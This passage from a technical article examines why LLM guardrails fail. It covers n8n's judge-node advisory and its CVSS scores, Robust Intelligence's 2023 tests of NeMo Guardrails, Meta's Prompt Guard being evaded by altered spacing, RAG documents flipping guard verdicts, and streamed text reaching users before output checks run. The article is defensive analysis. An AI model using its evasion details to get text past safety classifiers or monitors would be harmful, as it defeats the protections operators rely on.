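Malformed verdicts also occur without an attacker, for example when a model writes out its reasoning first and can reach its length limit before it gives a verdict. According to NVIDIA, the standard input and output checks in NeMo Guardrails treat the resulting empty reply as unsafe and block the text. NeMo's developers had to add a special rule to the fact check, which would otherwise have accepted an empty reply as a pass. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* warns that no single failure policy covers all of NeMo's checks, and advises developers to test how each one handles timeouts and malformed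 results. Langflow, another tool for building AI workflows, blocks by default when a model's verdict is incomplete or malformed.

### Why the risk remains

A developer can test the schema check conclusively by replacing the judge with a stand-in that returns broken verdicts and confirming that the guardrail blocks every one. The instructions and markers can't be tested this way, because their effect depends on how a particular model responds to text that nobody has written yet. The developer can only measure how often attacks succeed. If 300 test attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests).

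An attacker can also try again. Suppose a fix reduces the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 20% to 1%. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Failed attempts end up in the Fail branch, where the workflow can count them. If it locks a user out after five, the attacker's chance drops to about 5%.

The result also depends on which chat model the operator chooses. n8n's developers can improve the default prompt, but they cannot test it with every model a customer might connect, and a model's provider may update the model later. NVIDIA similarly warns that no single rail in its own product protects against every adversarial prompt.

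Operators who have edited the prompts may not get the full benefit of the upgrade. When an operator turns on the option to customise a judge's prompt, n8n displays the default wording for editing. Someone who changed one sentence before the upgrade may still have the rest of the old wording in their workflow. If the fix changed the default text, upgrading would probably not replace that copy. CVE Reports recommends reviewing custom prompts after the upgrade.

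For operators who cannot upgrade immediately, the advisory suggests two temporary measures but warns that neither fully removes the risk. The first is to limit access to trusted users. In a public support chat, this defeats the purpose of the guardrail, which the shop needs because it does not know who is writing. Limiting access also does little for a workflow that reads incoming email, because a trusted employee may run it on a stranger's message.

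The second measure is to assess what a bypass could do in practice and adjust the workflow accordingly, which is good advice even after the upgrade. If the chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, a bypass may produce nothing worse than an embarrassing reply, but if the next node can issue refunds, the operator should cap the amount or require a person's approval in a step that does not depend on the judge. By recommending this measure, n8n effectively concedes that a model judge should not be the only barrier in front of a costly action.

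### Two scores and a late CVE number

The advisory has two severity scores, 3.7 (low) under CVSS 3.1 and 6.3 (medium) under CVSS 4.0, though both describe nearly the same attack. The attack comes over the network, requires no account or help from another person, and does limited damage to integrity.

Under version 3.1, a flaw like this normally scores 5.3. This one scored 3.7 because the scorer rated the attack's complexity high. That rating lowers one factor in the exploitability term from 0.77 to 0.44, which reduces the term from about 3.89 to 2.22. The total is then 3.63, which is rounded up.

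Version 4.0 splits the old complexity rating in two. The scorer rated the effort needed to get around defences as low, but decided that the attack depends on particular conditions in the target system. The advisory does not name these conditions, but the choice of chat model is an obvious candidate. Version 4.0 then takes its score from a table based on experts' rankings of kinds of vulnerability, instead of adding up separate terms. The gap of 2.6 points therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the scoring systems, whereas in the LiteLLM case VulDB and Red Hat disagreed about the actual harm.

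The advisory labels the cause as CWE-20 (improper input validation) and CWE-693 (protection mechanism failure). CWE-693 fits well, but CWE-20 is very broad and could mislead a developer into thinking a stricter check on the user's message would solve the problem. If the cause was prompt injection, the newer CWE-1427 would describe it more precisely.

VulnCheck, a security company and CVE Numbering Authority, reserved CVE-2026-56349 for the flaw on June 20 and published the record on July 15, 139 days after n8n's advisory, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56349* (2026). It is unclear why the number came so late or who requested it. VulnCheck's *n8n* credits a reporter called akirilov and adds that attackers can "compromise workflow integrity", which n8n's advisory does not claim. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) repeats VulnCheck's score in *CVE-2026-56349 Detail*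 (2026) and gives no assessment of its own.

| Record | Published in 2026 | Identifier | Severity | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, from GitHub's advisory | February 26 | GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w | 3.7 (version 3.1) and 6.3 (version 4.0) | CWE-20, CWE-693 |
| GitLab | February 26 | GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w | 3.7 (version 3.1) | CWE-20, CWE-693 |
| Cybersecurity Help | April 23 | VU127201 | Low | CWE-693 |
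| NVD, from VulnCheck | July 15 | CVE-2026-56349 | 6.3 (version 4.0) | CWE-20 |

Because the CVE number came late, Positive Technologies' PT Security database also lists the flaw twice. *PT-2026-23993 · Npm · N8N* (2026) uses the GHSA number and rates the severity as low, at 3.7. *PT-2026-60115 · N8N · N8N* (2026), added in July, uses the CVE number and rates it as medium, at 6.3. Anyone counting n8n's vulnerabilities there could count this one twice. Both entries also carry the tag "RCE", for remote code execution, which nothing in the advisory supports. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, connects the GHSA and CVE numbers, but it lists version 2.10.0 as affected, although the CVE record marks that version as safe.

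### The 2023 dispute over NVIDIA's examples

n8n treated weak default instructions as a vulnerability. Three years earlier, NVIDIA had faced similar criticism over the example settings for NeMo Guardrails and had responded differently.

NVIDIA released the toolkit in April 2023. In *Right on Track*, Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research, promised "all the code, examples and documentation businesses need" to add safety to their applications. But the documentation described the examples as demonstrations of how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and recommended strengthening them before production use.

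On May 31, Robust Intelligence, which sold a competing product called AI Firewall, published *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), a test of version 0.1.0. The testers used NVIDIA's example of a chatbot that should discuss only a US jobs report, and reported that they could lead it to unrelated subjects. The rails also behaved differently from one session to the next, and in one conversation they rejected a legitimate question about the jobs report. The testers could not tell whether the inconsistency came from the rails, the model or both.

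In a second post, Robust Intelligence described a failure that involved no attack. The testers adapted NVIDIA's fact-checking example, which uses a model judge, to a chatbot selling 50 invented phone plans. The chatbot offered a customer a nonexistent plan number 55, and the judge let the answer through. NVIDIA's team attributed this to the model's difficulty verifying many facts in a single query. A reasonable fix would be to give the judge fewer facts at a time or to look up the plan number with ordinary code.

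The press focused on another experiment in the same post. The Financial Times' *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) reported that the testers got the system to release personal information from a database. The headline was too harsh on NVIDIA, because the toolkit had no rail for personal data at the time. Robust Intelligence had therefore written its own, including a model judge, and admitted that its prompt might be poor. The employee records were fake, and NVIDIA already discouraged developers from giving a chatbot access to sensitive data.

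Cohen told the newspaper that the toolkit was a "starting point" and that the tests had identified further steps needed for a production application. NVIDIA told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one root cause, but neither company named it in its published account. The testers advised their clients to avoid the software. They had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and both posts ended by offering a demonstration of AI Firewall. However, they had also shared their findings with NVIDIA and repeated its warnings about production use.

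NVIDIA has since added alternatives to the general-purpose judge. NVIDIA claims that Meta's Llama Guard moderates text significantly better than the self-check method, NeMo's own model judge. Since version 0.21.0, NeMo rejects invalid jailbreak-detection thresholds when it loads a configuration, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Since version 0.24.0, rail actions can return an explicit decision to allow, block or change a text. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* still warns that the sample self-check prompts are only a starting point.

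Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in October 2024 and used its technology in a product called AI Defense. Cisco later integrated AI Defense with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails.

Whether a weak example is a flaw in the software depends on what the project tells people to do with it. n8n presents its node as a way to enforce safety policies, and its default prompts apply when an operator adds a judge without changing the settings. If a user can easily defeat those prompts, the product does not provide the protection it advertises, and an advisory is appropriate. NVIDIA told developers to rewrite its examples, so a weak one is closer to a fault in a tutorial. Cohen's launch post weakens that defence, because a business that believed it had everything it needed might well have used the examples unchanged. Better examples would also not have fixed the inconsistent behaviour between sessions if the toolkit's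 own code caused it.

When n8n improves a default, a vulnerability scanner can flag older versions so that users know to upgrade. But a developer who copied NVIDIA's example into her own project would get no warning, because scanners compare version numbers and the copied text doesn't have one.

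## Meta's Prompt Guard: a trained detector and altered text

Prompt Guard is a small classifier that Meta released in July 2024 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers download it and run it on their own machines, usually to check each message before the main model receives it. Within a week, a researcher reported that it missed attacks with altered spacing and punctuation. Meta released a second version in 2025.

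### From text to a decision

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. A common word such as "refund" may be a single token, while an unusual surname may take three or four. The classifier then uses the token numbers to calculate one raw score for each label.

Version 1 has three labels. According to Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the model's published description (its model card), "injection" covers instructions to a language model in a place where they don't belong, such as a web page. "Jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override the application's own instructions, and everything else is "benign". People give chatbots instructions all the time, so Meta advises developers to check users' messages only for jailbreaks, but to check web pages and tool results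 for both. In outline:

```
tokens = tokenizer(text)          # at most 512 tokens
raw    = classifier(tokens)       # one raw score per label
prob   = softmax(raw)             # three numbers that add up to 1

if text came from the user:
    risk = prob.jailbreak
else:
    risk = prob.injection + prob.jailbreak

if risk > threshold:
    block
```

The softmax step raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of all three. Suppose a text gets raw scores of 2 for benign, 0 for injection and 1 for jailbreak. The powers are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.3, the guardrail would pass this text in a customer's message, where the risk is 0.24, and block it in a web page, where the risk is 0.33.

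The model has about 278 million parameters, roughly a thirtieth as many as GuardReasoner, and more than two-thirds of them are in the table that represents the vocabulary. It can run without a graphics processor, which makes it light enough to run before every request. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words of English. Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning every part, but its sample code simply cuts the text off after 512 tokens. A guardrail that copies this code doesn't scan the end of a long email.

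### Why altered text gets a low score

Text copied from a PDF often has stray spaces inside words. Most people would hardly notice "re fund" in a customer's message, but the tokenizer turns it into two unrelated tokens instead of the one for "refund". A large language model can usually recover the word because it was trained on enough messy text, but a small classifier trained to recognise attacks by their usual wording may not recognise the fragments. If so, the text gets a low risk score, because anything that fits neither attack label counts as benign.

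*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on the second version of Prompt Guard and related tools, describes jailbreaks as repetitive in wording and predictable in structure. That regularity is why a small model can detect them, and probably also why a change that leaves the meaning intact can hide them. Only the third of the four conditions, a correct judgement, fails here.

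Aman Priyanshu of Robust Intelligence, the company that had tested NeMo Guardrails a year earlier, described the flaw in a blog post on July 29, 2024. According to SC Media, he had reported it to Meta and opened a public issue in the GitHub repository for Meta's Llama models the week before. Meta reportedly acknowledged the flaw and began working on a fix. The flaw was thus public long before users had a corrected model.

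The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) classifies the flaw as a hazard, because nobody had reported actual harm. An AI system writes these assessments, and they are not consistent. It classified one of the linked news articles as an incident, though the article covers the same finding.

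The weakness is not peculiar to Meta. In 2025, researchers reported that altered text could evade six prominent detection systems, including Prompt Guard.

### What Meta changed in version 2

Meta changed the tokenizer so that inserted spaces and broken-up words would have less effect. Meta has published little about how the new tokenizer works. Anyone who converts the model for use in other software needs to include this tokenizer, because the weights alone don't contain the fix.

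Meta also simplified the model's task in version 2. Version 1 was meant to detect any instruction that might divert an application from its purpose, but it produced too many false alarms because the classifier has no information about that purpose. For example, "Send the report to Anna" is normal in an email assistant but suspicious in a product review. Version 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious, and Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* defines malicious text as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it would succeed.

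The training data also grew and included attacks that testers had found while trying to defeat earlier versions. Meta attributes the largest improvement to a change in the training objective. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. If a harmless text gets raw scores of 5 for benign and 0 for malicious, *p* is 0.993 and the penalty is about 0.007. Raising the benign score to 10 reduces the penalty to about 0.00005, so training keeps pushing the score up even though the classification was already right. The model can then fit the harmless texts in its training data too closely and raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless text.

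To counter this, Meta added a second penalty based on energy, which is −ln(eᵇ + eᵐ) for raw scores *b* and *m*. In the example, the energy is about −5 in the first case and −10 in the second. Penalising strongly negative energy on harmless texts stops training from rewarding ever greater confidence.

### What Meta measured

Version 2 comes in two sizes, named after their 86 million and 22 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary table). Meta compared both with version 1:

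| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2, 86M | Version 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AUC, several languages | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Attacks caught when 1% of harmless texts raise an alarm | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Attacks on agents prevented, at a 3% cost in completed tasks | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time per text on a data-centre GPU | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

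AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Chennabasappa and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 for the larger new model in English, which would make it slightly worse than version 1. The model card gives 0.998, which is more plausible, and the paper's figure is probably missing a digit.

Version 1 had an excellent AUC of 0.987 but caught only about a fifth of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. AUC equals the average share of attacks caught as the false alarm rate runs from 0 to 100%, so poor detection below 1% lowers it only slightly. Version 1 missed at least 78.8% of attacks in that range, which accounts for about 0.008 (0.01 × 0.788) of its 0.013 shortfall from a perfect AUC of 1. Most of its weakness was therefore in the one range where an operator with many customers would want to use it.

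The jump from 21.2% to 97.5% comes from a private benchmark, so nobody outside Meta can repeat the test. For agents, Meta measured a much smaller gain on public data from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Meta replayed recorded runs by ten language models and counted an attack as prevented if the detector raised an alarm at any point. The recordings contain only one type of attack, as the paper points out, and a recorded attacker can't change tactics after a failure.

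Priyanshu had reported that the detector was vulnerable to text with altered spacing. Meta states that the new tokenizer resists such text, but its published results don't show by how much, because none of these figures measures it separately.

### What users had to replace

Meta's web page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to migrate to the new model and calls it a drop-in replacement for the old one in every use. Version 2 appears to be the latest, since Meta's developer site still presents it as the updated model alongside much newer products such as Muse Glimmer.

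"Drop-in" is too generous. Version 1's sample code looks up the jailbreak probability in the third position of the output, and version 2 returns only two numbers. A developer who changes nothing but the model's name will get an error there, which is at least easy to notice. Code that compares labels by name can fail silently:

```
result = classifier(text)
if result.label == "JAILBREAK":      # in Meta's example, version 2 returns "MALICIOUS"
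    block
```

After the switch, this condition is never true and the guardrail blocks nothing. LiteLLM's keyword filter failed in the same way.

Some users also lose coverage they wanted. In one of Meta's examples for version 1, a tool's result contains an instruction to send the user to an outside website for a password reset. Version 1 gave it a risk score of 0.97. The instruction doesn't try to override anything, so it seems to fall outside version 2's definition of malicious. For such cases, Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend adding AlignmentCheck, an experimental tool that uses a model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request.

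Developers who fine-tuned version 1 on their own data, as Meta advised, have to do so again with version 2. They also have to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both versions.

Many people have not switched to version 2. Hugging Face, which distributes the model, at one point counted 897,744 downloads of Meta's version 1 in a month. Some time after November 12, 2025, its counter for the same model showed 4,494,080, though the period it covers is unclear. Automated systems can download a model repeatedly, so neither figure is the number of users. But version 1 is clearly still being downloaded, and an ordinary software update will not replace it because version 2 has a different name.

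### What a 1% false alarm rate costs

Suppose a company's chat service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The detector flags 90 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only about one in twelve flagged requests is an attack.

As in the example with OpenAI's jailbreak judge, attacks are so rare here that catching more of them barely helps. At the same false alarm rate, version 2's 97.5% detection rate would raise the number of correct alarms to 97 or 98, but there would still be 999 false ones. For half of the alarms to be right, a detector that catches 90 attacks could wrongly flag no more than 90 harmless requests, a false alarm rate of 0.09%. To show that a detector is that good, a tester would need to run it on about 3,300 harmless texts without a single false alarm.

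When Meta tested version 1 in 2024 on English data unlike its training data, the model caught 97.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless texts, which would mean nearly 3,900 false alarms in the example. On data similar to its training data, the false alarm rate was 0.4%, which would mean about 400. A company may therefore gain more by training the classifier on its own customers' messages than by waiting for a better general model.

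How much a false alarm matters depends on what the application does next. If it rejects the message, 999 customers get an unexplained refusal. It could instead send the 1,089 flagged messages, about 1% of the traffic, to a slower and more accurate check. That second check could remove false alarms, but it couldn't catch the ten attacks that the first one missed, because it would receive only flagged messages. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in CodeShield, Meta's guardrail against insecure program code. A quick scan of about 60 milliseconds is enough for around 90% of cases, and the rest go on to an analysis that takes around 300 milliseconds.

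### Four ways to repair a classifier

The quickest repair is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the classifier scores it. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation of a third-party software library, describes a function that removes spaces that break up larger tokens, and calls it a hotfix for Prompt Guard. The function is ordinary code, so a developer can write regression tests for it and install it the same day, but it handles only the alterations its author thought of. The documentation also describes the switch for this step, apparently by mistake, as controlling the length of the input, so a developer who handles only short messages might well turn normalisation off.

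Normalisation can also damage harmless text. Removing spaces may join separate words, or break code in programming languages where indentation matters. An application should therefore normally score the cleaned copy and send the original to the main model. But the guardrail then checks different text from what the model receives, and cleaning can remove something the model would have understood. Scoring both copies and acting on the higher risk avoids this problem, but it requires a second scan and causes some extra false alarms.

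Retraining can deal with alterations that no rule covers, if the training examples are varied enough. But it is slow. Nine months passed between Priyanshu's post and Meta's paper. Retraining can also make the model worse at something else. A maintainer has to test the new model on thousands of texts and accept that some verdicts will change for no obvious reason.

An operator can change the threshold in seconds, and Meta suggested raising it where a false alarm rate of 3 to 5% was too high for an application. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. On AgentDojo without a guardrail, 17.6% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. In the paper's main test, version 2 reduced successful attacks to 7.5%, a drop of 57%, while completed tasks fell to 47.0%, a relative loss of 1.5%. For the model card, Meta allowed a loss of 3%, and the same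 model prevented 81.2% of the attacks. If the threshold explains the difference, an operator can prevent many more attacks by accepting a small loss of usefulness.

Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch altered text, though. If the classifier detects nothing suspicious in the fragments, the risk score may be close to zero, and a threshold low enough to catch the text would also block many harmless texts. One of Meta's harmless examples, a tool's message that a user had logged in successfully, scored 0.024 with version 1, so a threshold of 0.02 would have blocked it.

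The remaining fix is to check exactly the text that the main model will receive, after the application has decoded, shortened and assembled it. This would not have helped with the spacing flaw, because Prompt Guard already received the right text and misclassified it. It does help with the 512-token limit, where the classifier scans only the beginning of a document but the main model receives all of it. The usual solution is to divide the document into overlapping parts, so that an attack isn't split at a boundary, then scan each part and use the highest score.

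Each extra part adds another chance of a false alarm. A 10,000-token document fills 20 parts without overlap. If each part has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the guardrail will wrongly flag about 18% of such documents (1 − 0.99²⁰). A threshold that works well for chat messages may therefore flag too many contracts to be useful.

### Verdicts that change when documents are added

Checking the complete text has another disadvantage, at least for larger guard models. Many applications add retrieved documents to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guardrail's verdict on the same question. They tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they instructed to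 act as guardrails. They did not test Prompt Guard.

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven existing test sets and retrieved the five best-matching English Wikipedia documents for each. They ran every guardrail on each question with and without the documents, and called a changed verdict a flip. A dependable guardrail should produce no flips, because the question is the same in both cases.

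On average, 10.9% of the verdicts flipped, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five models. About 72% of the flips went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts flipping, 90% of them from right to wrong. Since every question was harmful, for each 100 questions the documents caused it to miss roughly 22 that it had caught before and to catch 2 that it had missed.

The team repeated the test with 54,179 answers from eight language models, and on average 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. The answers had no correct labels, so the researchers judged a sample of 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

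A single document was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more made little difference. Randomly chosen documents also caused flips, though usually somewhat fewer. On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of the verdicts on the question flipped, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Encyclopaedia text seems to push the guardrails towards "safe", which makes them miss some harmful questions but corrects some false alarms on harmless ones. The effect resembles raising the threshold, except that it comes from the contents of the knowledge base rather than an operator's decision.

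She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced flips by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often used up its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in around 20% of cases. The second remedy, telling the guardrails to ignore the documents, reduced flips in three of the five guardrails on questions and in all five on answers. But on questions it also increased the proportion of flips for the worse in four of the five.

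Developers can leave the documents out of the check when they use these guardrails, which judge whether a question or an answer is harmful. Prompt injection is different because the documents may contain the attack. Scanning the user's message and each document separately, as Meta recommended for version 1, makes more sense there than scanning everything as one text. The scans should still cover every piece of text that ends up in the prompt.

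### A proof about every finite set of guardrails

No combination of these repairs can make a guardrail complete, according to a proof published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* explains that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that gets the AI system to disregard them, so adding a rule to cover one gap leaves others. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules capable of expressing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

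The result presumably applies only to useful systems, since a finite guardrail that rejected every message would be impossible to bypass.

Vassilev's proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find one or how many attempts, how much skill or how much money the search would take. It applies equally to both versions of Prompt Guard because both are finite. But an attacker could defeat version 1 with a change that took no skill and worked on almost any text. If the new tokenizer does what Meta claims, the same attacker now has to find another method. The proof doesn't measure this difference in difficulty, which is the difference that matters most to an operator.

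Vassilev recommends that organisations prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks, and that they keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails against each one until finding another takes more resources than attackers have. Meta defended the first Prompt Guard on similar grounds, arguing that less determined attackers mostly reuse well-known phrases, which are easy to detect, and that an attack has to get past both the classifier and the main model's own refusals. Meta found that the elaborate prompts most likely to overcome those refusals tend to be easier for the classifier to recognise. The spacing flaw weakened that argument because it let an attacker disguise an elaborate prompt from the classifier while keeping it readable to the main model.

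## NeMo Guardrails and the OpenAI Agents SDK: checking text while it is being sent

An output check can evaluate a whole answer only after the model has finished writing it. Most chat applications stream the answer, showing it to the user as the model writes it, so the user may have already read text that a check at the end blocks. LiteLLM skipped some of its output checks altogether. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and OpenAI's Agents SDK, the check runs and its result may be correct, but the result can arrive too late, which is a failure of the fourth condition.

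Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 600 tokens, or about 450 words. Without streaming, the user waits 12 seconds, plus the time the check takes, before seeing any text. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains that streaming shortens the wait for the first token but leaves the pace after that largely unchanged.

### NeMo's settings for streamed answers

NeMo Guardrails divides a streamed answer into chunks and checks them one at a time. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists four settings with these defaults:

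```
enabled:      False    # allow streaming together with output rails
chunk_size:   200      # new tokens in each check
context_size: 50       # earlier tokens that the next check reads again
stream_first: True     # send each chunk before checking it
```

If an operator has output rails and tries to stream while `enabled` is off, NeMo stops with an error, which is much better than LiteLLM's silent failures. But the error message lists only two fixes, turning `enabled` on or not streaming, and doesn't mention `stream_first`. An operator who just turns `enabled` on gets the riskier order, sending text before checking it, without having chosen it.

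Suppose the chatbot writes another customer's account number and completes it at token 120. With the default settings, the check begins at token 200, so another 80 tokens are sent first. At 50 tokens a second, the account number is complete after 2.4 seconds and the check starts after 4 seconds. If the check takes half a second, NeMo detects the account number at 4.5 seconds, then adds a JSON error to the stream and closes it.

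The 200 tokens stay on the user's screen unless the application removes them, and NVIDIA describes removing them as the caller's responsibility. An application that prints whatever it receives, as NVIDIA's short Python example does, would probably show the account number followed by a line of error code.

With `stream_first` off, NeMo checks the chunk before sending it, so the user never sees the account number. But the user has to wait four seconds for the first 200 tokens and another half second for the check.

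NVIDIA describes the default order in two ways. In *Stream Smarter and Safer*, tokens go to the user as the model generates them, while NeMo collects a copy for the check. In the configuration guide, NeMo collects 200 tokens, sends them, and then checks them. The 80 extra tokens go out either way, but the wait is very different. If the guide is right, the user waits four seconds even when sending comes first, and the operator has given up the protection to save half a second. An operator can find out which description is right by timing the first token under both settings.

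The table compares the arrangements for the 600-token answer, assuming that the model keeps writing during each check:

| Arrangement | First text appears | Last text appears | Unchecked text the user may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No streaming | 12.5 s | 12.5 s | None |
| Check first, 200-token chunks | 4.5 s | 12.5 s | None |
| Check first, 50-token chunks | 1.5 s | 12.5 s | None |
| Send first, after collecting 200 tokens | 4 s | 12 s | Up to 200 tokens |
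| Send first, as the model writes | Almost at once | 12 s | Up to 200 tokens, or about 225 if sending continues during the check |

Only the first wait matters much to a human reader. A 200-token chunk is about 150 words, which takes more than half a minute to read at 240 words a minute, and the next checked chunk arrives four seconds after the first. A small first chunk followed by larger ones would therefore suit many chats, but NeMo's documentation describes only one chunk-size setting, which applies to the whole answer.

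### Why each check rereads some earlier text

A chunk ends at 200 tokens, even in the middle of a sentence or a number. If an account number runs from token 197 to token 204, it is split between two chunks, and neither half looks like an account number. NeMo therefore includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk in the next check. The second check covers tokens 151 to 400, which include the whole number, while the user receives only tokens 201 to 400 as new text. With these settings, any passage of up to 51 tokens falls entirely within at least one check.

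Text that has already been sent can't be taken back, even with the overlap. Even when text is checked before it is sent, the beginning of the number has already passed the first check and reached the user. Four tokens of an account number are probably harmless, but the first half of an abusive sentence may not be.

The checks can also miss longer violations. Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to recommend investments. An answer names a fund at token 100 and tells the customer to put his savings into "it" at token 260. The second check starts at token 151, so the detector never reads the name and the advice together. A model judge that would have blocked the complete answer might pass both chunks. The second condition also fails here, because the guardrail reads less of the answer at once than the customer does.

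NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need a lot of context, such as checks for invented facts, and warns that with 128-token chunks, checks may miss violations that cross a chunk boundary. The configuration guide has a low-latency example with 50-token chunks and 20 tokens of context. With those settings, only 30 more tokens would follow the account number before the check. But the 600-token answer would need 12 checks instead of 3, which raises the cost and the risk of a false alarm. The guide's "safety-first" example uses 300-token chunks and checks them before sending, so at this speed the user would wait six seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing any text.

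*Stream Smarter and Safer* is too optimistic about streaming in places. It claims that checking each chunk keeps partial answers from exposing unsafe content, but its sample configuration sends chunks to the user before checking them, and the article warns that objectionable text might already have reached the user. It also gives "delayed detection of issues" as the safety risk of turning streaming off. The check does come later without streaming, but nobody sees the answer until the check has finished.

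### Output guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's open-source library for building applications from agents, with versions for Python and JavaScript. A guardrail in the SDK is a function that a developer writes, which sets off a "tripwire" if it finds a violation. The SDK then raises an error and halts the run.

Output guardrails always run after the agent completes, according to OpenAI's documentation for the Python version. In a streaming application, the order of events is roughly this:

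```
for piece in stream(agent, message):
    show(piece)                    # the user reads along

# only now is the answer complete
if output_guardrail(answer) finds a violation:
    raise an error                 # the user already has the text
```

OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review recommends output guardrails for checking or redacting the final output "before it leaves the system". They can do this only if the application waits for the complete answer before sending it. The guide discusses streaming only in connection with human approvals, so developers have to work out for themselves that streamed text is an exception.

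The evidence that OpenAI considered this conflict and declined to change it comes from a secondary source. Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed issue 300 in the Python project's tracker as "not planned". The reason it gives is that checking the entire response before delivery would mean holding it back, which would defeat the purpose of streaming. It is unclear whether this reason came from the maintainers or from Theory Delta.

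Theory Delta reviewed the source code of version 0.11.1 in March 2026 but did not run it, and it rates its confidence as medium. The SDK has changed a good deal since then, and OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 on November 24. The closure is plausible, but a single secondary account is weak evidence for it. The timing of output guardrails is better established because OpenAI documents it.

"Not planned" is also a vague label. A maintainer can choose it because a request is mistaken, would take too much work or isn't a priority. GitHub's standard tool for closing inactive issues also applies it by default.

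Developers using the OpenAI Agents SDK can check streamed text as it arrives, but for ordinary text agents they have to write the checking code themselves. Theory Delta overstates the problem when it concludes that streaming makes the SDK's guardrails "decorative". The error it cites comes from input guardrails, which a developer can require to finish before the model starts. Output can also be checked without holding back the entire response, as NeMo does by checking it in chunks. The SDK's realtime agents, which hold spoken conversations, run output guardrails about every 100 characters by default and can interrupt the answer. OpenAI also provides an example script for streaming guardrails with the SDK.

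### The argument over speed and side effects

The maintainers explained their priorities in a related discussion about input guardrails. *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025), a pull request from March 29, 2025, pointed out that version 0.0.7 started the input check and the agent's first step at the same time. If a guardrail forbids deleting files and the agent can work on the file system, rach wrote, the agent might delete a file before the check finishes. The pull request made the agent wait for the check to finish before taking its first step.

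Three days later, a maintainer, rm-openai, closed the pull request without merging it and called the behaviour "intended/documented". Developers who wanted the check to run first could call it in their own code and start the agent only if it passed. When rach asked why, rm-openai cited speed, the usual reason for running checks in parallel.

That is a good argument for a chatbot that only answers questions, but a poor one for rach's agent, where saving a second or two could cause someone to lose a file. A later bug report, on version 0.1.0, described the same kind of problem. The input guardrail raised its error correctly, but the agent's tools ran anyway.

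The SDK now has a setting, `run_in_parallel=False`, that makes the agent wait for the input check, as rach wanted. Developers have to set it themselves because parallel checks are the default, including in the JavaScript version, according to OpenAI's documentation. Output guardrails don't have this setting.

For more direct protection, developers using the SDK can attach a guardrail to a tool that changes things. The guardrail runs before every call to that tool, even in the middle of a run. But these guardrails only work on functions that developers define themselves, not on the built-in shell tool or hosted tools such as web search. An agent that deletes files through the shell therefore needs a different safeguard, such as restricted file permissions.

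### Holding back, stopping, withdrawing or warning

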